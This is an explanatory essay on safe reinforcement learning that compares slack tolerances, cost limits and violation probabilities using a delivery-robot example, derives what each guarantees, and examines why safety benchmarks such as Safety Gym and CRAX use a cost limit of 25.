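# Choosing slack tolerances, cost limits and violation probabilities in safe reinforcement learning

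## The three numbers and what each one controls

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the return is the total reward over that run. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the expected return. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer also wants the agent to avoid certain events along the way. For example, a walking robot should not fall or overload its joints, and a robot arm should not hit the person beside it.

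Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure safety with a separate signal, the cost, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every collision. They argue that nobody can tell before training how safe an agent a given penalty will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. In Safety Gym, the collection of simulated robot tasks they introduced, the cost is 1 on each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other, so the total for an episode is the number of unsafe steps.

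Having two separate signals doesn't settle how much cost is acceptable. Demanding zero cost may rule out every useful policy, so someone has to supply a number. It can be a slack tolerance τ, which limits how far safety may fall below the best attainable level, a cost limit d, which caps the average cost, or a violation-probability level δ, which caps how often anything unsafe happens. These can lead to different behaviour on the same task, as a small invented example shows. A delivery robot must choose one of three routes and use it for every trip.

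| Route | Return | Expected unsafe steps per trip | Probability of at least one unsafe step | Average unsafe steps on a trip that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 30 |

The last column is the expected number of unsafe steps divided by the probability of having any. Route B might cross a crowded yard, where the robot briefly brushes past somebody on every other trip. Route C might follow a canal, with many unsafe steps on one trip in ten and none on the rest.

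### A limit on expected cost

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. A CMDP adds a cost and a limit d. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the problem is

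$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

When d = 1, only routes A and B qualify, and the robot takes B because it has the higher return. When d = 3, all the routes qualify and the robot takes C. If d is below 0.2, no route qualifies, so the problem has no solution.

Ray and colleagues describe the cost limit d as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that a person fixes before training, so Safety Gym supplies the cost signal but no limit. They want a limit because safety tends to saturate, meaning that past some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

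The meaning of a limit d depends on how costs are totalled. Ray and colleagues add up the raw costs in an episode. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each cost by a discount factor γ for every step of delay before adding it. A policy that is unsafe on all of 1,000 steps has a raw total of 1,000 but, at γ = 0.99, a discounted total of about 100. A limit of 50 is therefore much stricter on the raw total than on the discounted one. The limit also applies to the average over episodes, so Route C meets a limit of 3 with nine clean trips and one with thirty unsafe steps.

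Lagrangian methods, a widely used family of algorithms for this problem, turn the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight on cost in a combined objective,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

and training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ itself. The adjustment is a small step η times the excess cost, $\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$, so λ rises while cost is over the limit, falls while it is under, and never goes negative. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, compares λ to a fine for each collision, which the trainer of a self-driving car keeps raising until the collision rate is acceptable.

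Suppose the delivery robot trains with d = 1. It starts at λ = 0 on route C, 2 over the limit, so λ climbs. Route C is worth 20 − 3λ and route B is worth 14 − λ, so B overtakes C at λ = 3. The cost then sits exactly on the limit and λ stops moving. Nobody had to guess the 3. It is the slope of the return–cost frontier, the curve of policies for which no other policy has both higher return and lower cost: going from B to C buys 6 more return for 2 more unsafe steps. (From A to B the rate is 5 per unsafe step, so any λ between 3 and 5 gives route B.)

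At d = 2 the same procedure never settles. Route C is 1 over the limit and route B is 1 under, so λ hovers around 3 and the robot keeps switching between them. Splitting trips evenly between the two routes would give an average cost of 2 and an average return of 17, compared with a return of 14 from B alone. That is why the example bars randomising. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that an optimal CMDP policy may have to randomise, whereas a strict order of priority among objectives doesn't require it.

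Cost can also swing because the multiplier accumulates past excesses and so responds late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats d as the setpoint of a feedback controller, like the target temperature on a thermostat, and shows a robot's cost overshooting the limit and falling back throughout training. So d is the cost limit for the policy that training aims to produce, and the policies along the way may well exceed it.

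### Slack, and how it differs from a fixed threshold

Lexicographic learning puts objectives in strict order of priority and uses a lower one only to choose among policies that are good enough on the higher ones. If "good enough" meant exactly optimal, the lower objective would rarely have any influence, because exact ties are rare. Slack widens the field. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition for any number of objectives. For a safety objective $J_1$ and a task objective $J_2$ it comes to

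$$\Pi_\tau=\Bigl\{\pi:\ \max_{\pi'}J_1(\pi')-J_1(\pi)\le\tau\Bigr\},\qquad\text{then}\quad \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\tau}J_2(\pi).$$

The method finds the best attainable safety, keeps every policy within the slack τ of it, and picks the one with the highest return. If the robot's first priority is low expected cost, the best attainable value is route A's 0.2 unsafe steps. A slack of 0 leaves only A. A slack of 1 allows up to 1.2 unsafe steps, and the robot takes B. A slack of 3 allows up to 3.2, and it takes C.

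Skalse and colleagues write ε for the slack allowed on a whole policy and τ for the tolerance that the learning algorithm applies to each decision. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimated value on the top objective is within τ of the best, then filters those actions by the next objective. A reported "slack of 0.1" could refer to either, and the difference matters because an agent that gives up a little safety at each of several hundred decisions can finish the episode with a safety total far below the best attainable.

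An absolute threshold is a fixed value at which the higher objective counts as satisfied, regardless of the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between slack and a threshold with travel time. Arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time is a slack requirement, while arriving within 30 minutes is a threshold. They also observe that Skalse and colleagues need very small slack values, which in practice don't accommodate a user who would gladly trade some of the first objective for the second. Slack that small serves to treat near-equal actions as equal. A designer who would accept one more unsafe step for a better delivery record is instead using "slack" to mean the amount of safety they are willing to trade.

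Once the best attainable cost is known, a slack on whole policies is equivalent to a cost limit. For the robot, slack 1 is a cost limit of 1.2. But a fixed slack and a fixed limit can give different results when the surroundings change. Suppose roadworks add one unsafe step to every route, so the expected costs become 1.2, 2.0 and 4.0. With slack 1, the robot still takes B, because 2.0 is within 1 of the new best. With a cost limit of 1, the CMDP has no solution. Under Tercan and Prabhu's thresholded ordering, with the threshold at 1 unsafe step, the robot takes A, because the ordering ranks policies that miss the threshold by how close they come to it.

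According to Skalse and colleagues, an advantage of lexicographic methods is that a designer need not know beforehand how safe the agent can be. This is convenient, especially in an unfamiliar environment, but the same slack permits 1.2 unsafe steps per trip before the roadworks and 2.2 after them, and it never imposes a ceiling. A threshold keeps the ceiling fixed, but a designer who knows little about the task may set it too low for any policy to meet or too high to constrain anything.

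### A permitted probability of violation

A chance constraint drops the counting of unsafe steps and limits the probability that any occur:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}_{\pi}\bigl(\text{at least one unsafe step in the episode}\bigr)\le\delta.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists this as the joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers all the steps of an episode together. At δ = 0.05, only route A qualifies. At δ = 0.1, route C also qualifies, and the robot takes it because its return of 20 is higher than A's. Route B fails at both values because half of all trips on it include an unsafe step, even though its expected cost is a third of C's. No value of δ makes the robot choose B, because any value high enough to allow B also allows C, which has a higher return.

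So the ranking of B and C flips with the choice of formulation, even before a limit is chosen. Under a cost limit, thirty unsafe steps in one trip count the same as one unsafe step in each of thirty trips. Under a chance constraint, nothing after the first unsafe step in a trip counts. The chance constraint describes the harm better if the first contact breaks the robot or injures someone, while the cost limit is better if the harm is wear on a gearbox, which adds up. Ray and colleagues mention a version in between, which limits the probability of the total cost reaching a chosen amount.

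Averages can also mislead when a bolder action makes the outcome both more variable and more costly on average, as when a robot moves faster or a doctor prescribes a higher dose. In such systems, which Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) consider in *Safety by Design*, expected cost can stay below its limit while single outcomes are catastrophic.

A violation probability also needs a unit, such as per step or per episode. The robot's figures are per episode, where an episode is one trip. A level of 0.001 per step allows a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps, so for an episode of that length it is much looser than a level of 0.1 per episode.

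### Violation probability and confidence

Papers use "δ = 0.05" for two different guarantees. Dragazis and Pacchiano study a problem with one decision per round, such as setting a dose for each patient in turn, and require toxicity to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ in every round. Their algorithm meets this requirement by adding a safety margin to the predicted toxicity. The margin grows as δ shrinks, from about 2.1 units of noise at δ = 0.1 to about 3.0 at δ = 0.01. They call δ a "confidence level", but it is a violation probability, the share of rounds in which toxicity may exceed the threshold. They use a separate symbol, δ′, for the risk that their estimate of the patients' response is wrong.

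*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses δ for that statistical risk. Its agent learns a model of how a robot moves, and the constraint is an ordinary limit d on expected cost. The probability that the paper's statistical claims about the model are correct is 1 − δ, which is a confidence level in the proper sense.

A value of δ = 0.05 can mean two things. If δ is the violation probability per trip, one trip in twenty can go wrong even if everything the engineers believe about the robot is true. If δ is the complement of a 95% confidence level, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the engineers' guarantee doesn't hold. Even if it holds, the guarantee may only be that the robot averages no more than three unsafe steps per trip, which means it takes route C.

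The letters are no guide to any of this:

| Letter | Quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Tolerance on the value of a single action | Skalse and colleagues |
| τ | Absolute threshold on an objective | Tercan and Prabhu |
| τ | Threshold on cost | Dragazis and Pacchiano |
| δ | Permitted probability of violation, per round | Dragazis and Pacchiano |
| δ | Probability that a statistical guarantee fails | Vignola and colleagues |
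| δ | Limit on risk | Shakerinava and colleagues |
| d | Limit on expected cost, and also the probability level in a chance constraint | Ray and colleagues |

### What the definitions leave open

None of these definitions fixes the number, and Spoor and colleagues remark that people often set the cost limit arbitrarily. This raises some factual questions, including which values researchers and robot engineers use and how much learned behaviour changes when they pick a different one. For the delivery robot, every limit from 1 to just under 3 gives the same route, but the last small increase to 3 triples the number of unsafe steps. Experiments can show whether behaviour in real tasks changes as abruptly.

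Experiments cannot settle whether C's extra return is worth having. The people on the canal path are exposed to the unsafe steps, while someone else benefits from the return. Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the system's human designer. This makes clear who sets the number, but leaves open what entitles the designer to set it and what reasons the designer would have to give before anyone else should accept it.

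## What the mathematics says the numbers guarantee

Anyone choosing a slack tolerance, cost limit or violation probability should first know what it rules out. A theorem or a short calculation can show this for each of them, and the guarantee is usually weaker than the setting's name suggests.

### Slack small enough to give nothing away

Skalse and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimated action values, converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. Such a policy gives up none of the first objective and, subject to that, none of the second. Most of the conditions are standard: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The condition on slack is

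$$0<\tau<\min_{i,\,s,\,a\neq a'}\bigl|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')\bigr|,$$

where $q_i(s,a)$ is the true long-run value, on objective i, of taking action a in state s. So τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, in any state, on any objective.

A slack τ between zero and the smallest gap in true safety value only compensates for estimation error. During training the agent works from estimates, and two equally safe actions might have estimates of 4.998 and 5.001. With τ = 0, the agent would discard one of them because of noise and could not use the task objective to choose between them. If τ were larger than the smallest gap, the agent would treat a slightly less safe action as tied with the safest one.

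A τ that meets the condition therefore involves no trade-off, because the final loss of safety is zero. In general, nobody can check the condition before training, because its upper end depends on the true values that the agent is training to find. Skalse and colleagues concede this and call the condition "quite strong". Taken literally, the condition also rules out every τ if there is a single exact tie, because the smallest gap is then zero. Yet exact ties are the very cases in which a strict ordering lets the lower objective decide. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero gap.

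Their supplement suggests letting τ shrink towards zero during training, slowly enough to stay above the error in the estimates. If τ shrinks too fast, the agent can wrongly and permanently exclude a tied action. They conjecture, without proof, that a schedule tied to how fast the estimates are changing would have a formal guarantee. Another option is to set τ as a proportion of the best action's value, which helps when the scale of the rewards is unknown.

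For a τ of any size, they prove a weaker result. Once training has run long enough,

$$J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\pi)\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

where π\* is a lexicographically optimal policy and γ is the discount factor. The same bound holds for the second objective. The agent can lose τ at the first decision, γτ at the next, γ²τ at the one after, and these losses add up to τ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the multiple is 100, so a slack of 0.05 per decision permits a loss of up to 5.

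The loss can get that large. Skalse and colleagues show this with a single state and two actions, one of which gives slightly less reward at every step. In a safety version, a robot could choose at each step between standing clear and a careless action with a 5% chance of an unsafe step. The careless action is only 0.05 worse each time, so it always passes the filter, and a robot whose task objective favours it even slightly will choose it at every step. The discounted loss is 5. Over a 1,000-step episode without discounting, the robot averages 50 unsafe steps.

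No such bound holds for the third objective or any below it. Suppose a robot ranks safety first, then delivery time, then battery life. Slack on safety admits extra actions, and one of them may be marginally faster than any the strict ordering would have allowed. The robot takes that action however much battery it uses. With three or more objectives, then, a small τ doesn't guarantee that the third and lower ones will come out nearly as they would under the strict ordering.

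### Slack per decision and slack on the whole policy

Designers more often start from the total loss they would accept and need a per-decision setting that respects it. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, solve this by running the same sum backwards:

$$\tau_{\text{step}}=(1-\gamma)\,\tau_{\text{total}}.$$

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, a total slack of 5 allows a loss of 0.05 per decision. The rule guarantees that the loss stays within the total from every state, even if every decision uses its full allowance. Wray and colleagues call this a worst-case guarantee and add that users can relax it in practice. They apply the rule to route planning for a car that can drive itself only on some roads. For an alert driver, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the car can choose more roads where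 it drives itself, while for a tired driver those roads come first and there is no slack.

The allowance gets smaller still when the planner is approximate. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, treat a car that cannot observe directly whether its driver is tired and has to work with probabilities, called beliefs. With exact planning the rule is unchanged. A practical planner computes values only at a sample of beliefs, and its error comes out of the slack:

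$$\tau_{\text{step}}=\max\Bigl\{0,\ (1-\gamma)\,\tau_{\text{total}}-\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_B\Bigr\}.$$

Here $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ is the range of the one-step reward, and $\delta_B$ is the largest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one, on a scale from 0 to 2. With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 5, the permitted slack per decision is positive only if $\delta_B$ is below 0.0005, which requires an extremely dense sample of beliefs.

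Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein raised a more basic objection in 2015, which Miura, Wray and Zilberstein restate in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. Per-decision slack restricts the agent's actions more than the total requires, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the total. For example, the delivery robot chooses its route once, at the start, and route B has 0.8 more expected unsafe steps than route A. A total slack of 1 should permit B, but at γ = 0.99 the rule converts that total to 0.01 per decision, so B fails at the first junction and the robot takes A. It would do the same if B's return were 14,000 instead of 14. The rule excludes B because it spreads the slack over hundreds of decisions, while this robot needs it for only one.

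Raising the per-decision slack to 1 would let the robot take B, but the guaranteed limit on the total loss would then be 100. Tercan and Prabhu consider slacks within the bound generally too tight to express what users want, and they cite Pineda and colleagues' observation that an algorithm that ignores the bound can still be useful in practice. That may well be right, but experiments would then be the only evidence that the algorithm is safe.

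Pineda and colleagues instead apply slack to the whole policy, measured from the start state. Miura and colleagues explain that each slack is then equivalent to a cost limit, so the planner can handle the objectives in order by solving a series of constrained problems. The slack then limits the total loss, at least for trips that begin in the start state. Checking from every state is stricter. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its lexicographic approach as conservative because it checks the constraints for each possible initial state, presumably including some that the system would hardly ever start from.

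With whole-policy slack, as with CMDPs, the best policy may have to randomise. In Miura and colleagues' example, one path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while the other costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path 30% of the time, which lowers the second cost to 0.7. Without randomising, the agent can't use the slack, and the second cost stays at 1. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large problems in general.

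### What an average cost leaves open

A cost limit applies to the whole policy from the outset, so this accumulation problem doesn't arise. The trouble, as with route C's one bad trip in ten, is that it constrains only an average. Take episodes of 1,000 steps and an expected cost of 25 unsafe steps. All of these policies have exactly that expected cost:

| Unsafe steps in an episode that has any | Share of episodes with any |
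|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

The first policy is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, while the last is unsafe throughout one episode in forty and has no unsafe steps in the other thirty-nine. An episode can have at most 1,000 unsafe steps, so at least 2.5% of episodes must contain violations for the average to reach 25. A reported cost of 25 is therefore consistent with violations in anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of episodes. In testing, twenty episodes of the first policy would all contain unsafe steps, but twenty episodes of the last would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

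Markov's inequality extracts what the average does imply. If C is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}.$$

Every episode with at least k unsafe steps adds at least k to the total cost, so the average cost limits how many such episodes there can be. With an expected cost of 25, at most half of all episodes can have 50 or more unsafe steps, at most a quarter can have 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can be unsafe at every step. When k is 25 or less, the bound of 25/k is at least 100% and rules nothing out. It therefore doesn't limit the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, which a designer would want to know if a single contact could injure someone.

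The inequality limits that share only when the expected cost is below 1. An expected cost of 0.05, for example, guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. An algorithm that can handle only expected costs can therefore enforce a chance constraint at level δ if the designer sets d = δ, which Wachi and colleagues describe as a conservative approximation. It can be very conservative. At δ = 0.1, routes A and C satisfy the delivery robot's chance constraint, but their expected costs are 0.2 and 3, so neither meets a cost limit of 0.1 and the problem has no solution.

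If the cost signal counts only the first unsafe step in an episode, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation, and d = δ is exact. The agent's state then has to record whether a violation has already happened. Discounting makes the limit too loose to guarantee this probability. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at step 500 adds only about 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a policy that is certain to fail at that point still meets a limit of 0.05.

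### The multiplier as the price of a tighter limit

Write V(d) for the best return attainable under a cost limit d. The slope of the return–cost frontier, at which the multiplier settles, is then

$$\lambda^*=\frac{dV}{dd},$$

which is the return lost for each unit by which the designer tightens the limit. The slope depends on where the limit stands. If the delivery robot may randomise between routes, the price is 3 for limits between 1 and 3, and 5 between 0.2 and 1. Above 3 it is zero, because the robot already has the route it wants. Below 0.2 no price is high enough, since no route is that safe.

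If the agent can randomise between two policies, it can achieve any combination of return and cost on the straight line between them, so the curve of best returns never falls below that line. Each equal tightening of the cost limit therefore sacrifices at least as much return as the one before. Once training has converged, the multiplier λ gives the rate at which return would fall if the chosen limit were slightly stricter. It describes the frontier only near that limit, and before convergence it mostly reflects past violations of the limit.

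The price also has a ceiling as long as some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. If such a policy π₀ exists, then

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V(d)-J_R(\pi_0)}{d-J_C(\pi_0)}.$$

For the delivery robot at d = 1, route A gives a ceiling of (14 − 10)/(1 − 0.2) = 5. Slater's condition requires that some policy lie strictly inside the constraint. Skalse and colleagues rely on this condition in a second family of their algorithms, which use Lagrange multipliers. These algorithms apply the slack to a policy's overall performance so that the condition holds.

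At d = 0 the condition fails. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost below zero, and this ceiling on the price disappears. The training rule from the first section becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,J_C(\pi),$$

in which nothing can make λ smaller. It rises after every update with any measured cost and stands still otherwise. Suppose an untrained agent averages 50 unsafe steps per episode over its first 100 updates, with a step size η of 0.01. That brings λ to 50. If the agent then learns to avoid every unsafe step, λ is still 50 at the end of training, and a single estimated contact outweighs almost any gain in return. A multiplier trained this way is a record of early mistakes, and reading it as a price would be wrong.

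A limit just above zero causes almost as much trouble as a limit of zero. In *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) apply a multiplier to the probability of completing a stretch of driving safely. After each update, they add the required probability minus the achieved one to a running total. If the requirement is exactly 1, the total can never fall. If it is 0.999, a perfect policy lowers the total by only 0.001 per update, so one update at a safety probability of 0.5, which adds 0.499, takes 499 perfect updates to undo. In the meantime the policy can become extremely conservative. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues slow or stop the running total while the shortfall is large.

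Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the cost limit should be zero where any violation is a catastrophe, and they drop the multiplier. A cost limit of zero is equivalent to a chance constraint with a violation probability of zero, because non-negative costs can average zero only if violations have probability zero. Their method requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible with a small policy change. They prove that, for an idealised version on finite problems, the cost converges to the lowest attainable value and, if β is below 1, the return converges to the best among policies with that cost.

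Setting β to 1 can leave the agent stuck with a poor return. In Wagner and colleagues' example, the rewarding route leads through a state where one of the actions is unsafe. An agent that always takes the largest available cut in cost learns to avoid that state instead of learning to act safely in it. Somebody still has to choose β, but in the idealised case any value between 0 and 1 leads to the same final cost and return. Changing a cost limit, such as 25, can change the result. Wagner and colleagues object that positive limits mix up specifying the problem with tuning an algorithm, though they accept such limits for costs like wear or energy use.

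### Risk per step, per episode and per hour

A chance constraint states the frequency of violations directly, provided that everyone knows the unit. If violations at different steps are independent and each step has probability p, the probability of at least one in N steps is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A violation probability of 0.0001 per step gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, which raises the chance to 97%.

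Published violation probabilities need the same conversion. In Peng and colleagues' driving task, a car must keep a minimum gap to the car in front for 40 steps of a tenth of a second each, or four seconds in total. Their stricter setting allows a 0.001 probability of violating this constraint during those four seconds. An hour contains 900 such periods. If they were independent and each just met the requirement, the car would have about a 59% chance of getting too close at least once in the hour.

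Violations are rarely independent, since a robot that has drifted too close to a wall at one step is probably still too close at the next. The union bound avoids the assumption. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_N.$$

If each step has a violation probability of 0.0001, a 1,000-step episode can have anywhere from a 0.01% to a 10% chance of containing a violation. The 10% is the union bound, and independent violations come close to it, at 9.5%. The chance falls to 0.01% if one episode in 10,000 violates the constraint at every step and the rest never do.

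A designer can also use the bound to divide a risk budget. If the permitted chance of violation over 1,000 steps is 5%, each step can have a probability of 0.00005, and the total will stay within 5% regardless of how the violations depend on one another. The shares needn't be equal. If 100 of the steps cross a crowded yard, the designer might give them 0.04 of the 0.05, or 0.0004 each, and spread the remaining 0.01 over the other 900 steps at about 0.00001 each. The designer can also divide the budget among hazards, such as collisions and falls.

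Dividing the violation budget across steps wastes part of it when violations cluster. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the per-step probabilities sum to the expected number of unsafe steps, so the union bound is the same as Markov's inequality at k = 1. Route C has all its unsafe steps on one trip in ten, so its true violation probability is 0.1, but the sum is 3. A designer who relied on the sum would reject the route at any δ, even though it exactly meets a requirement of 0.1.

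### The value itself

All of these results assume that the number has already been chosen. A designer can use them to convert a per-decision slack into a total, or a per-step risk into an hourly one, and so notice when a setting permits more than intended, but they don't show that 5% is acceptable and 10% is not.

A cost limit of zero still requires a judgement about how much harm to accept. If strong wind or a sensor fault can defeat every policy, no policy has zero cost. Wagner and colleagues' result then guarantees only the lowest attainable cost, which may still be too high for the robot to go out at all. Where zero cost is attainable, requiring it means giving up any extra return that unsafe policies would have earned, and the theorem doesn't establish whether avoiding the harm is worth that loss.

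The multiplier comes closest to showing whether a limit is a good one, because it gives the rate at which return rises as the limit is loosened. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2, that rate is 3 units of return per unsafe step. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the rate would be 30, even though the robot and its routes were the same. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a unit of return and the harm done by an unsafe step, and the CMDP specifies neither.

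## The values that published benchmarks use and the reasons they give

Researchers have to set a slack tolerance, cost limit or violation probability before training can start, whether or not anyone has worked out how bad an unsafe step is. The values they chose appear in papers, software documentation and default settings. In one family of simulated benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, the cost limit is nearly always 25 per episode, and the researchers who built the benchmarks don't explain why.

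### Where 25 comes from

Safety Gym, the first of these benchmarks, has 18 environments, one for each combination of three simulated robots, three tasks and two hazard levels. The robots are a simple one that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The tasks are reaching a series of goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The lower hazard level has some unsafe elements, and the higher level has many. Depending on the task, the robot has to avoid marked areas, fragile vases or moving objects. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

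Safety Gym does not specify a cost limit, so Ray and colleagues set one for their own experiments, using d = 25 for every constrained algorithm on every task. They report this value in a paragraph about network and batch sizes. They calculate that it comes to 0.025 per step, or unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps, but give no reason for allowing that many.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" justifies having a cost limit by arguing that beyond some point an agent is safe enough, but it doesn't argue that 25 is that point in any of its 18 environments. It would be surprising if the same limit were right for a robot that strays into a marked area and one that runs into moving objects.

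The limit also affects which algorithm ranks best. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that misses the limit below every agent that meets it, however high its return. They compare agents that meet it on return and on average cost per step over all of training. They report results relative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost in its plain form. Averaged over the 18 environments, two algorithms with Lagrange multipliers nearly met the limit and earned 24% and 33% of PPO's return. A third, Constrained Policy Optimization, earned 78% of PPO's return but exceeded the limit by 59% as much as PPO did, so it ranks below the other two. A user who could accept more than 25 unsafe steps might well prefer it.

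### How 25 spread

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added new robots, new tasks, and problems in which several agents each control part of one body. They tested 16 algorithms and set a cost limit of 25.00 for all the constrained ones. They say their appendix gives the settings "and their rationales". There they explain what goes wrong if the Lagrange multiplier starts too high or too low, or changes too fast or too slowly, but they give no such explanation for the cost limit.

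A fixed limit of 25 demands very different amounts of restraint from one task to the next. Ji and colleagues report the cost that PPO runs up when nothing holds it back:

- When Doggo pushes a box, PPO's cost is about 33, so meeting the limit means cutting it by a quarter.
- When the car drives to goals among a few hazards, PPO's cost is 59, and the limit demands a cut of 58%.
- With denser hazards on the same car task, PPO's cost is 216 and the cut is 88%.
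- When a humanoid robot runs under a speed limit, PPO's cost is 960 because it speeds on almost every step. The cut is 97%.

On the car task, PPO's return hardly changes between the two hazard levels (32.6 and 31.6). With a Lagrange multiplier to limit cost, the return falls from 14.6 to 0.6 as the hazards become denser. Denser hazards would make the task harder under any cost limit, but the limit stayed at 25 when the number of hazards increased.

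OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* is a page of results for a software library by many of the same researchers. All its safe algorithms ran with a cost limit of 25.00, and the page again gives no reason. The algorithms don't all apply this limit in the same way. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier aims to keep the average cost at or below 25. In the task where the car presses buttons among a moderate number of hazards, its average cost is 55.5, with a standard deviation of about 90. Two other algorithms end an episode early once its cost reaches the limit, and both have a cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation. For those two, the limit applies to every episode, which is a much stronger requirement than a limit on the average.

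*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June 2026, still uses a default limit of 25 per episode for all eight of its tasks, but the episodes no longer have the same length. A robot arm reaching for a target has 200 steps, while a robot pushing a block has 2,000. The Lagrangian algorithms in CRAX divide the limit by the episode length to get an allowance per step. This allowance is 0.125 for the arm and 0.0125 for the pusher, so the limit is ten times stricter per step for the pusher.

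In some CRAX tasks, the cost of a step depends on how serious the violation is, so a total cost of 25 could come from a few bad steps or many slight ones. When a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, the cost grows with how far the robot exceeds the allowed height. When a two-legged walker has to avoid hazards on a path, stepping on the edge of a hazard adds less cost than landing in the middle.

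PPO, which takes no account of safety, stays under the limit on the easiest level of both these tasks, with average costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit has no effect there. On that level of the low-ceiling task, all eight algorithms count as safe, and PPO ranks first because it has the highest return.

Elsewhere in CRAX, the cost limit determines which algorithm ranks first when results are close. On the easiest task of driving to goals, FOCOPS has a return of 37.2 but counts as unsafe because its cost is 25.1. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ranks first with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The difference in cost is only 0.2, well within the uncertainty of around 5% that Tomilin and colleagues give for their results on this task, which is more than one unit at a cost of 25.

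Reusing an old cost limit lets researchers compare new results with old ones. Ji and colleagues compared their versions of four algorithms with earlier implementations, all with a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues compared their version of a task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, with a closely matched version in Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions settled near a return of 3,000 and a cost of 25, which is decent evidence that the new software behaves like the old. Different limits would have made the two sets of results harder to compare.

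Comparability with the older benchmark is a reason to keep 25 only on tasks that have not changed. This reason does not apply to the goal and pushing tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues made harder. They warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

### Other limits

Stooke and colleagues introduce their method with a graph of Doggo learning to press buttons in Safety Gym under a limit of 200. The caption states the limit but gives no reason for it. This limit allows unsafe interactions on 20% of steps, eight times as many as the limit of 25. Joshua Achiam is an author of both the paper that uses 200 and the one that uses 25.

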